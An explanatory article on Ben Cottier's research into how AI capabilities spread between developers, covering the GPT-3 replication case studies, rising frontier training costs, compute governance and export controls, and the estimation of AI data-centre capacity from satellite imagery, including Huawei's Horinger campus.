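# Ben Cottier on the concentration of AI computing power, the spread of AI capabilities, and what they mean for governance

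## Background: how AI can concentrate and spread at the same time

Ben Cottier studies what it costs to build the most advanced AI models and how fast their abilities spread to other developers. He took a master's degree in AI at the University of Edinburgh and worked as a software engineer. In 2022, on a fellowship at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he spent roughly 500 hours tracing how other groups acquired language models like OpenAI's GPT-3. The result was Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, his first large project in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that could steer AI. Cottier then moved to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. According to Epoch AI's profile page, *Ben Cottier*, he is now a senior researcher who leads its work on AI data centres and is also interested in AI costs and the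 diffusion of capabilities.

Concentration and spread seem contradictory. The cost of training a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, is growing about 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and few organisations can keep paying. Yet the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. How can fewer organisations afford to train frontier models while more can reach any given level of ability?

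The word "concentrated" causes part of the difficulty because it can mean several things. The forum essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three questions: who develops the leading models, who runs them as a service, and who decides what they do. A handful of firms could develop every leading model while many companies host them and millions of people decide how to use them. One commenter objected that the three are linked, since whoever controls development and hosting can cut everyone else off. Cottier's cost research is about development, as is the puzzle of how AI can concentrate and spread at the same time.

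### What goes into a model, and how it gets out

Cottier considers four inputs to AI development. Compute is the processing power used in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Data is what a model learns from, and its relevance and variety matter as well as its amount. Algorithmic insights can be new methods, such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or discoveries about how to use existing methods, such as the scaling laws that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. Talent is the people who can make the other inputs work, which takes difficult engineering when a training run spreads over many chips.

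Models, code, datasets and methods can all pass from one developer to another. Cottier calls this diffusion and sorts cases by the final step through which the newcomer gets hold of the thing:

- Open publication: the original developers put it where anyone can take it.
- Replication: another group trains its own model from scratch to the same design. Cottier counted a copy as successful if it came within two percentage points of the original on shared tests.
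- Incremental research: a group makes a small change to a known method and ends up with something comparable or better. No copy changes hands, but a group that can do this could probably have replicated the original too.
- Leaks and theft: an insider posts the files without permission, or an intruder copies them.

The Rethink Priorities study deals mainly with the first three, which Cottier found to be the most common and the easiest to identify, though he acknowledged that thefts leave fewer public traces than research papers do. In a hybrid case, a developer queries someone else's model through its public service and trains a new model on the answers. Cottier classified this as replication because the developer still has to train the new model.

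A newcomer's costs depend heavily on whether it has to train a model or only run one. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. Running the model, called inference, uses those weights to answer a question. In *GPT-3-like models are now much easier to access and deploy*, Cottier (2022) estimated that the total compute cost of developing a GPT-3 replica from scratch was about $13 million. Someone who had downloaded BLOOM, a free model of about the same size, could rent the machines to run one copy for $240 a day, enough to produce 150 million English words.

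Cottier first concluded that even the largest uses of such a model would cost less than developing it. In February 2023 he revised this view. He now thought that running the most successful commercial models uses much more compute in total than developing them. Even so, a developer has to fund a whole training run up front, since a partial run is worth little, while a user can buy only as much running as they need. Running a model also gets cheaper very quickly. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* found that the price of a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level, though the steepest drops were recent and may not last.

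### One curve, two effects

The clearest answer to the puzzle comes from three governance researchers, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Picture a graph with dollars spent on training along the bottom and the performance of the resulting model up the side. Two conversions lie between them. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. If i is the investment, the performance is

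p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h stands for the price performance of hardware and f_a for the efficiency of algorithms. Both improve over time, so the whole curve moves. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5.

The shift means that a given level of performance costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also means that a given budget buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. Because both effects come from the same improvement, diffusion alone does not remove a leader's advantage. The improvement that lets a small company train last year's best model also lets the largest spender train a better one.

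Pilz and colleagues trace this process for three kinds of developer: large investors who push the frontier, secondary firms with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academic groups with very little. A new ability appears once performance crosses a threshold. The large investors reach that threshold first, and for a while only they have the ability. Secondary firms gain it after further efficiency improvements, and individuals eventually do too, but by then the large investors have moved further ahead. A dangerous ability, such as automating cyberattacks, would spread in the same order, which leaves the time between its discovery and its spread for building defences.

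### Two rivals

In this example, which uses assumed rates and is not Cottier's, a leading developer spends $100 million on a training run and multiplies that sum by 2.4 every year. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Two rivals start with $10 million each. One raises its budget as fast as the leader does, and the other keeps its budget at $10 million.

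| Leader's model from | Leader's spending | Dollar gap to the growing rival | Growing rival matches it after | Fixed rival matches it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | $100M | $90M | 14 months | 2.1 years |
| Year 1 | $240M | $216M | 14 months | 2.9 years |
| Year 2 | $576M | $518M | 14 months | 3.7 years |
| Year 3 | $1,382M | $1,244M | 14 months | 4.5 years |

The growing rival has to make up a factor of ten. Its own budget growth and the falling cost together give it a factor of 2.4 × 3 = 7.2 a year, so it needs ln 10 / ln 7.2 ≈ 1.17 years, or 14 months, to match each model. Meanwhile the dollar gap grows almost 14-fold in three years, so the market is closing up in dollar terms even though the rival stays 14 months behind.

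The fixed rival benefits only from the falling cost. It matches the leader's first model after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. The leader's model from a year later cost 24 times the rival's budget at release, so the rival takes 2.9 years from then to match it. The wait is about 0.8 years longer for each later year's model. The fixed rival's capabilities therefore improve every year, but its lag behind the leader also grows.

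The starting sum is small by current standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, though that covers far more than one training run. The size of the starting sum does not affect the delays, which depend on the ratio between the budgets and on the two rates.

The example's threefold annual fall in cost is probably too cautious. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The evidence on software is much weaker. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Combined with the chip figure, the bottom of that range gives almost exactly the example's threefold rate, while the best guess gives roughly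 fifteenfold. At the fifteenfold rate, and with the leader's spending growing 3.5-fold a year, the growing rival would trail by about 7 months. The fixed rival would take 10 months to match the first model and 16 months to match the next year's. Both rivals catch up sooner than in the example, but the fixed rival still falls further behind for as long as the leader keeps raising its spending.

### Where the simple picture bends

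The basic model assumes, for simplicity, that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new efficiency, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. The first assumption already doesn't hold in the example. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) relax all three in a longer version of the paper.

AI developers probably don't benefit equally from advances in hardware and algorithms, partly because the leaders have become secretive. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do. And some methods help more at large scale. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's article on software progress, switching from an older network design to the Transformer cut the compute needed for the same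 result 6-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. If that pattern holds at the frontier, the biggest spenders gain the most from advances that help everyone, though this is a long extrapolation from such small runs.

Other evidence suggests that followers can catch up faster. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs can save a developer most of the compute. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far. On that measure, the compute needed for a given level halves every two months. This is a better guide to how fast a follower can catch up than to how fast the frontier moves. At that rate,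 the fixed rival's wait would be much shorter.

A performance lead can also lose much of its value. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them little since. When a task has such a ceiling, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller developers catch up. In contests such as financial trading, by contrast, a slight advantage can bring most of the profits.

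The largest departure concerns the third simplification. If the leader publishes its weights, nobody else has to pay for training that model, and the wait in the table drops to zero for anyone who can afford to run it. Another well-funded developer can also set the delay for everyone behind it by releasing its models openly. If the growing rival does this with each of its models, the fixed rival gets the equivalent of every frontier model after 14 months, instead of the two to four and a half years it would have needed to train its own.

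### The policies at stake

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling AI chips and data centres, or by using information about them. Pilz and colleagues favour overseeing the largest computing clusters because the most capable models probably come from them. They add that regulating who can create a given dangerous model gets harder as the compute needed to create it falls.

Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, or access to them, to particular countries. In the example, a control that doubled the growing rival's price of compute would add about four months to its delay just once, while a control that slowed the growth of its computing power would add to the delay every year.

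Rules on open release would determine whether and under what conditions a developer may publish a model's weights. Pilz and colleagues want developers of advanced models to use structured access instead, by which they mean giving the weights only to responsible researchers. A developer can withdraw a service or tighten its terms, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

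## 2022: how GPT-3's abilities spread, and the case for governing compute

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Anyone else who wanted such a model had to train one, so the next two years show how long it can take other developers to match an expensive, closed model. For the Rethink Priorities study, Cottier traced nine models: GPT-3 and eight that resembled it. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if its developers used at least 10²³ FLOP to train it to predict text and it used all of its weights on every input. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two, the Chinese model PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B from the independent research collective EleutherAI, were clearly weaker. Cottier consulted about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He warned that many of his estimates could be far off, with ranges that often span a factor of ten.

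DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3, but waited another year to announce it. Google's main AI group took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Meta made the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, which came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3 by Cottier's count. Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, whom Cottier estimated at roughly 1,000 people. Other companies had built similar models since May 2021 without releasing them. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration that included one.

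### Why the copy cost a seventh as much

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

These are Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Most of the fall in cost came from better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, while Meta had its successor, the A100, which rented for a similar price. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, against 125 trillion for the V100, and more than twice the memory, so a large model fits on fewer chips. Meta also seems to have used its chips better, reporting that it reached 47% of their peak speed, against 21% for GPT-3. If both runs needed the same number of operations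 and an hour on either chip cost the same, the differences in peak speed and utilisation alone would make the copy about 5.6 times cheaper. Cottier cautioned that developers may measure utilisation differently.

Another saving came too late for Meta. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, often called the Hoffmann or Chinchilla laws, which implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The compute for a training run is roughly

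C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and saw 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion weights and 1.17 trillion tokens should make equally good predictions for 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third as much. On rented machines, that final run would cost about $1 million. He guessed that some 20 more groups would build GPT-3-like models in the next two years, or about 100 if skill were no obstacle.

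### What held everyone else back

Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle and expertise the second. He estimated that in an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training text. The ranges are very wide (3 to 81 times for salaries), and salaries don't reflect how hard it is to find people who can do the work. EleutherAI is the clearest case of a compute shortage. It set out to replicate GPT-3 with free machines from the cloud company CoreWeave, could not get enough chips, and settled for a much smaller model. One of its lead contributors put the chance that the team had the necessary skill at 40–50%, which Cottier thought was too high.

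Skill and money can partly replace each other. Cottier captured this in a simple model of a project's compute budget, which amounts to

B = K × Q × r × d / U.

Here Q is the number of operations in the final run and r is the rental price of an operation at full speed. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute of the final run, d is the fraction of the rental price the developer pays, and U is the fraction of peak speed it achieves. For a copy of GPT-3 on A100 chips, Q × r was about $0.82 million. A top lab with its own hardware might manage K = 2, d = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips might need K = 5, d = 0.63 and U = 0.3, for about $8.6 million. Cottier thought four people with two years of relevant experience between them could succeed on a budget of around $10 million. Since the budget rises in proportion to r,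 a policy that doubled the price of compute would add far more dollars to the weaker team's budget than to the top lab's.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the engineers and the data. Cottier thought they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that larger ones would improve so predictably. He guessed that GPT-3 sped up their work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months. OpenAI had deliberately made its paper dull and skipped the usual blog post. Public interest stayed low for about six weeks, then rose sharply in July 2020 when early users posted demonstrations on Twitter. Cottier ranked this publicity as the biggest accelerator of diffusion, ahead of donated compute and free software. Compute policy can do little about such publicity, because a rival with plenty of chips only needs to learn what is worth building.

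### The diffusion cascade

A closed model's abilities can spread even if no one outside its developer gets the weights. Other developers publish tools, datasets, smaller models and details of their methods, and each release makes the original easier to reproduce. Cottier called this a diffusion cascade.

OpenAI did not release or explain the software it used to spread GPT-3's training over many chips. Nvidia supplied much of what was missing with Megatron-LM, a free package for training large models, and in 2021 published a paper on scaling such training to thousands of chips. EleutherAI, Meta, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the collaboration behind BLOOM all used Megatron-LM code. A graduate student who had replicated the earlier GPT-2 said that, with Nvidia's code and enough money, a high-school student could do it. EleutherAI also published its own training text, the Pile, and Meta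 used part of it to train OPT-175B.

OpenAI helped too, by publishing GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model learns. Good settings usually take many trial runs to find. In *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), Cottier estimated that knowing them saves 8% of the compute needed for a replica, with a range of 1% to 20%. EleutherAI based its settings on GPT-3's. Cottier also estimated that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers and experience. He thought code released long after a model would speed up the top developers by a month at most. The cascade therefore helped followers catch up more than it helped leaders advance.

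Delaying publication can slow a cascade. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to powerful models.

### From GPT-3 to compute governance

Cottier studied diffusion because it might affect the development of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Diffusion could bring such AI sooner, since even the leading developer can build on what others share. It also affects who leads, by how much, and how many developers have a realistic chance of building transformative AI.

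Cottier's argument for governing compute starts with why GPT-3-like models stayed scarce. Training was very expensive, and developers did not publish the weights. Diffusion is much easier to limit when both conditions hold. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use it without paying to train it. If training becomes cheap while weights stay secret, rivals can train their own versions as long as they know how. Developers would then have to rely on security and on keeping their methods secret, which he expected to be harder overall.

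OpenAI at first held back the largest version of GPT-2 but released smaller ones, and training the largest took about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Cottier thought these two differences helped explain why GPT-3's release strategy limited diffusion better than GPT-2's. For a fuller comparison, he recommended Shevlane's dissertation *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is about attempts to govern how AI researchers share their work.

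If cost is one of the two barriers, access to compute is an obvious place to intervene. Cottier believed that compute deserved more effort than the other two technological inputs, data and algorithmic insights. He expected growth in compute to stay crucial to AI progress even if development methods changed a great deal, and he thought compute was the easiest of the three to govern. The case studies support his view of compute as a barrier, at least for 2020 to 2022, but they provide much less evidence about how easy it is to govern. The high cost of training GPT-3 was a market price, and none of the nine cases tested whether a government could raise it for some developers and not others. Cottier left specific compute policies out of the project because other researchers had already covered them and he wanted to promote more neglected ideas.

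A compute barrier also weakens over time. Cottier accepted that better hardware may eventually let every model spread, but a barrier can change who keeps up within six months or a year, and how much time there is to prepare.

### Four aims and some tentative proposals

Cottier thought four outcomes were both good and achievable enough to pursue:

1. Delay transformative AI by reducing diffusion.
2. Have fewer developers in the lead.
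3. Help more favourable developers to lead or to extend their lead, ideally without speeding up AI overall. He judged developers by their good intentions, their competence (including at safety) and their openness to criticism.
4. Reduce the risks of the second and third aims by supporting scrutiny of the leaders and some research outside them, mainly on aligning AI with human intentions.

The second and third aims make concentration at the frontier a goal of policy. That is sensible if a crowded race is the greater danger, but not if nobody can tell which developers are favourable or if outsiders can't hold the leaders to account. The history of GPT-3's imitators doesn't show which of these conditions hold, and Cottier had only low to medium confidence in the project's lessons for governing transformative AI.

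His concrete proposals dealt with data and insights. He argued that developers should avoid publishing large new datasets. If there is enough demand, they could instead offer structured access, which would let outsiders train models on the data without receiving a copy. As far as Cottier knew, nobody had proposed this for datasets before. He also endorsed structured access to the most advanced models, where users work with a model through a controlled service and never hold the weights, when there is a strong enough case for using the models in research or business.

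On insights, Cottier wanted policy teams at the labs to hold private talks with top developers about the risks of disclosing important methods. He guessed there was a 20% chance (range 1% to 50%) that well-prepared talks would lead developers to publish one fewer insight a year as important as the Hoffmann laws. He also wanted the labs to spend more on protecting their research from theft and leaks, but said he had not studied the costs and benefits closely enough to be more specific.

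Cottier called the proposals on data, talks and security "probably worth doing" but said that his belief could easily change. He wrote that the next step was to think more about whether to do them at all. His caution seems right, because a lack of data or insights had not held back most of GPT-3's imitators, so restricting these would have mattered less than restricting compute. The case for restricting data and insights is stronger if training a dangerous model becomes cheap.

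### Objections and corrections

Several readers doubted that findings about GPT-3 would apply to other models. One pointed out that much smaller organisations had quickly matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Cottier replied that Stable Diffusion took about 5 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly a sixth as much as GPT-3. Its developers also used A100 chips, which he thought could be about six times more cost-effective than the chips used for GPT-3. Together, these differences would make Stable Diffusion about 36 times cheaper to train. Another reader gave figures of $5 million for GPT-3 and $300,000 for Stable Diffusion, which would make it about 17 times cheaper.

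Either ratio fits Cottier's argument, since a cheaper model should spread faster. But if the delay depends on a model's cost, the 23-month figure is weak evidence about AI in general. Cottier admitted that he had not looked into whether image generators were easier to build for other reasons. He guessed that if his cases did not generalise at all, the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average.

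The public record may also omit some of the fastest diffusion. One commenter guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after its founding, because some of its staff had built GPT-3. A company that hires people with such experience avoids much of the second barrier.

The most damaging correction concerned OPT-175B. Cottier had counted it as a successful replication because it scored about two percentage points below GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, which just met his threshold. But people who had used both models said OPT was much worse in practice. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He later said he probably would not class OPT as a successful replication if he were starting again.

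If OPT is excluded, an open model as good as GPT-3 took more than 23 months to appear. The next candidate in Cottier's research is GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.AI, which came out 27 months after GPT-3 and also required approval to download. The correction therefore strengthens his claim that diffusion was slow. It weakens the cost comparison, because Meta's $1.7 million run did not produce a model as good as GPT-3, although the price of compute did fall.

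In February 2023, Cottier reversed his view on the cost of running models, mainly because of figures from the companies themselves. He had estimated that the compute for even the largest worthwhile use of a GPT-3-like model would cost 20% as much as the compute for developing it, with a range of 10% to 68%. But Facebook had reported that about 70% of the power capacity of its AI infrastructure went to running models, against 20% for training and 10% for experiments. At Google, running models took about three-fifths of the energy used for machine learning. These figures are only a rough guide to compute because they measure power and energy.

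The correction did not change his preference for targeting development. It does suggest, though he did not argue this, that if running models takes most of the compute, limits on compute also restrict how widely a developer can use a model it already has.

### How the publication forecasts turned out

Cottier was 70% confident that, in every year until transformative AI, the top three language model developers would publish less on average than they did in 2022. He expected them to protect their technical lead and commercial secrets, to avoid attention from regulators, and to worry about misuse. He was also 65% confident that Google would openly publish fewer of its best language models.

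The first forecast looks right so far. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 was an early sign. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the labs do not release such details. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the lab had introduced stricter vetting of research papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports that the changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, meant to keep competitors from benefiting. Cottier had listed that motive first. He had also noted that labs have a reason to publish, because they want to attract researchers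 who value publishing. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks where AI staff move, told Fortune that the new rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to such researchers.

Broader measures are less useful for judging the forecast. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023, the index's first year, to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, so there was no overall decline. The index also covers many companies outside the top three and has no score for 2022. One of the leaders, OpenAI, also released an open model in August 2025, as Fortune reported at the time, though it kept its strongest models closed.

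The forecast about Google has held up. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* names IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba among the companies whose flagship models are open, but not Google. The forecast was easier than it looks, though, because Google was already withholding the weights of LaMDA and PaLM, its latest large models in 2022. A former Google engineer told Cottier that ethical concerns were the main reason.

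In *Publication decisions for large language models*, Cottier also expected some developers to keep releasing models in reaction to the leading developers' secrecy for at least five years. Meta, EleutherAI and the BLOOM collaboration had all released models partly for this reason. He gave a 70% chance that some developer able to match the best models within a year would keep spreading such abilities on purpose. In that case, secrecy would protect the leaders' own weights, but models about as capable would become available to everyone a year or so later.

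## 2023 to 2026: the rising cost of the frontier, data centres and export controls

Cottier's 2022 case for governing compute relied on a cost barrier that lasts only if the frontier keeps getting more expensive. In January 2023 he published Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which estimated the compute cost of the final training runs of 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022. The cost had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly threefold a year or tenfold every two years. At that rate, the frontier becomes too expensive for any organisation whose budget grows more slowly.

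Cottier warned that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller. The version of *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* on the Effective Altruism Forum starts from a guess of $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025 and assumes that growth then slows to about 1.6-fold a year. On those assumptions, the cost passes $233 billion (about 1% of 2021 US GDP) in 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. Cottier was even more cautious about these projections, and soon removed them from the charts so that readers would not mistake them for reliable predictions.

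### Pricing a training run

The 2023 study estimated the cost of most training runs from an average trend in chip prices. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) instead used the prices of the chips that developers trained on. It covered 41 frontier models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

A chip outlives the training run, so charging its whole price to one model would overstate the cost. Cottier and colleagues charge only the value the chip loses during the run. They assume that this loss comes from progress in hardware, which makes old chips worth less at a rate of r = 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If P is the price of a chip with its share of the server and networking, and the run starts t years after the chip became available, the chip's value at the start is

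V = P / exp(t × r × ln 10).

After one year it is worth about 72% of its price. If the run takes H chip-hours in total, the amortized hardware cost is

A ≈ V × (H / 8,760) × r × ln 10,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Electricity comes on top. Take an invented case with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each and a 90-day run that starts a year after the chips came out. Each chip is worth about $21,700 at the start and loses about $1,730 of that during the run. The run costs $17 million plus electricity, on hardware that cost $300 million.

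By this method, the cost of frontier training has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Growth rises to about threefold a year without the models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices had to be guessed because Google does not sell them. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to about 2.8-fold a year.

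As a check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the same chip-hours by what cloud companies charged to rent the chips. Costs came out about twice as high on average, but they grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. This is good evidence that the trend does not depend on how one prices a chip-hour, but it does not test the chip-hour figures, because both methods use them.

The paper also revises Cottier's earlier estimate of how projects divide their spending between compute and staff. In 2022 he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries in an average project. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29–49% of the total development cost. Part of the change is due to accounting, since the new figure includes company shares given to staff and a lower charge for hardware. But even without shares, staff accounted for at least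 19%. GPT-4's developers listed 284 contributors, compared with 25 for GPT-3, so the scarce staff needed at the frontier have also become a large expense.

### The billion-dollar forecast

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its final training run had an amortized cost of about $40 million, the highest in the study. The start of 2027 is 3.8 years later. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the most expensive run would then cost

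$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion.

The answer is sensitive to the growth rate:

| Growth per year | Most expensive run at the start of 2027 |
|---|---|
| 2.0-fold (low end of the interval) | $0.6 billion |
| 2.4-fold (central estimate) | $1.1 billion |
| 2.9-fold (high end of the interval) | $2.3 billion |
| 3.5-fold (Epoch AI's 2026 estimate) | $4.7 billion |

The central estimate was that the cost would pass $1 billion in November 2026. Leading developers do not publish what their runs cost, so outsiders cannot check this directly. Indirect evidence suggests that the forecast was too low, if anything. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. A $1 billion run would also be only about a tenth of Anthropic's estimated computing bill for July to September 2026. The largest runs have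 probably passed $1 billion, but it is unclear by how much.

### Who can pay up front

The amortized cost is the right figure for judging whether a model was worth training, but a poor guide to who could have trained it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times the amortized cost of the run. A newcomer with $40 million could have bought only a twentieth of the cluster, too little to train GPT-4 in the same time. It would have needed all the chips at once, and enough other work for them afterwards to avoid a loss. It could have rented the chips instead, but only if a cloud company owned a cluster of that size and was willing to lease it out.

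The cost of acquiring the hardware for the most expensive AI model has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued from GPT-4, the cost would reach roughly $26 billion at the start of 2027. Only large companies and governments can raise such sums.

In 2022, Cottier wanted fewer developers in the lead, but in the 2024 paper he and his colleagues take no position on whether the benefits of concentration outweigh the risks. They write that a small number of frontier developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but that the public might have too little oversight of a very powerful technology. Concentration could also narrow the range of perspectives that shape AI, especially by shutting out academics. They ask developers and policymakers to consider these trade-offs.

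Much of what concentration means for governance depends on facts that a cost study cannot supply. Three companies can race as hard as thirty, and each has a larger investment to recover. Oversight depends partly on what governments can find out, and concentration helps because a few enormous facilities are easier to find than many small ones.

### Measuring data centres

Cottier's recent work is about AI data centres. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so nearly all the money is needed before the site does any useful work.

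Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a Google site to 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. Each record-holding site belonged to Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, which implies that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

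Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, show how such estimates work. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and Horinger is its flagship AI campus, in Inner Mongolia. The estimate has four steps:

1. Find the power. Computers turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much they can use. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images by type and size. One zone of the campus had so few cooling towers that they ruled out powerful AI chips there. Four buildings elsewhere had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
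2. Find out what is running. Water vapour over a cooling tower is one sign, and so are coloured smears in an image where fans are turning. Three of the four buildings were in operation by August 2026.
3. Work out the chips. The images do not show them, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed four months between sale and use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that the racks are about 76% full, which is the reported figure for the surrounding district. The result is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.
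4. Convert. A 910C performs like about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would be only about an eighth as large. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then, so the gap between the largest sites would widen.

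### What the images offer compute governance

Large data centres take long enough to build that an outside observer gets some warning. At Horinger, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025. A government could use satellite images to count a rival's capacity before it comes into use, or to check a promise not to build. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes such imagery as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements. Its author worked on Epoch AI's data centre project, so it is more an application of that project's method than an independent test.

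By September 2026 Epoch AI's database still covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. Smaller sites are harder to find, and a developer can spread its work over several of them.

The more serious gap is in knowing how a data centre is used. Epoch AI notes in its definition of an AI data centre that the same building may be used to train models, run experiments or answer customers' questions. Enforcing a limit on dangerous training runs would require telling these uses apart, but cooling towers look the same in each case. Knowing who owns a site doesn't establish who uses it either. SpaceX owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists Anthropic as its user. The table lists no owner or user for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that Epoch AI projects will take the record in November 2027.

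ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme that would require cloud companies to establish who their clients are. That seems right, so a regulator can use satellite images to decide where to ask questions but still needs the operator's records.

### One site and a whole country

Horinger is a useful test of what Huawei can build with its own chips. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. This ranking is somewhat uncertain, because Epoch AI's June table lists Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents, well above Horinger. Either way, no known Chinese site comes near the American record.

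But Cottier and Bye estimate that by August Horinger had taken only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March, so the 7% figure does not compare China's total computing power with America's. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. Those totals include ordinary data centres, so they overstate how close China is in AI, but they show that one campus using 170 megawatts reveals little about the country's total capacity. Everlyn and colleagues also report that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

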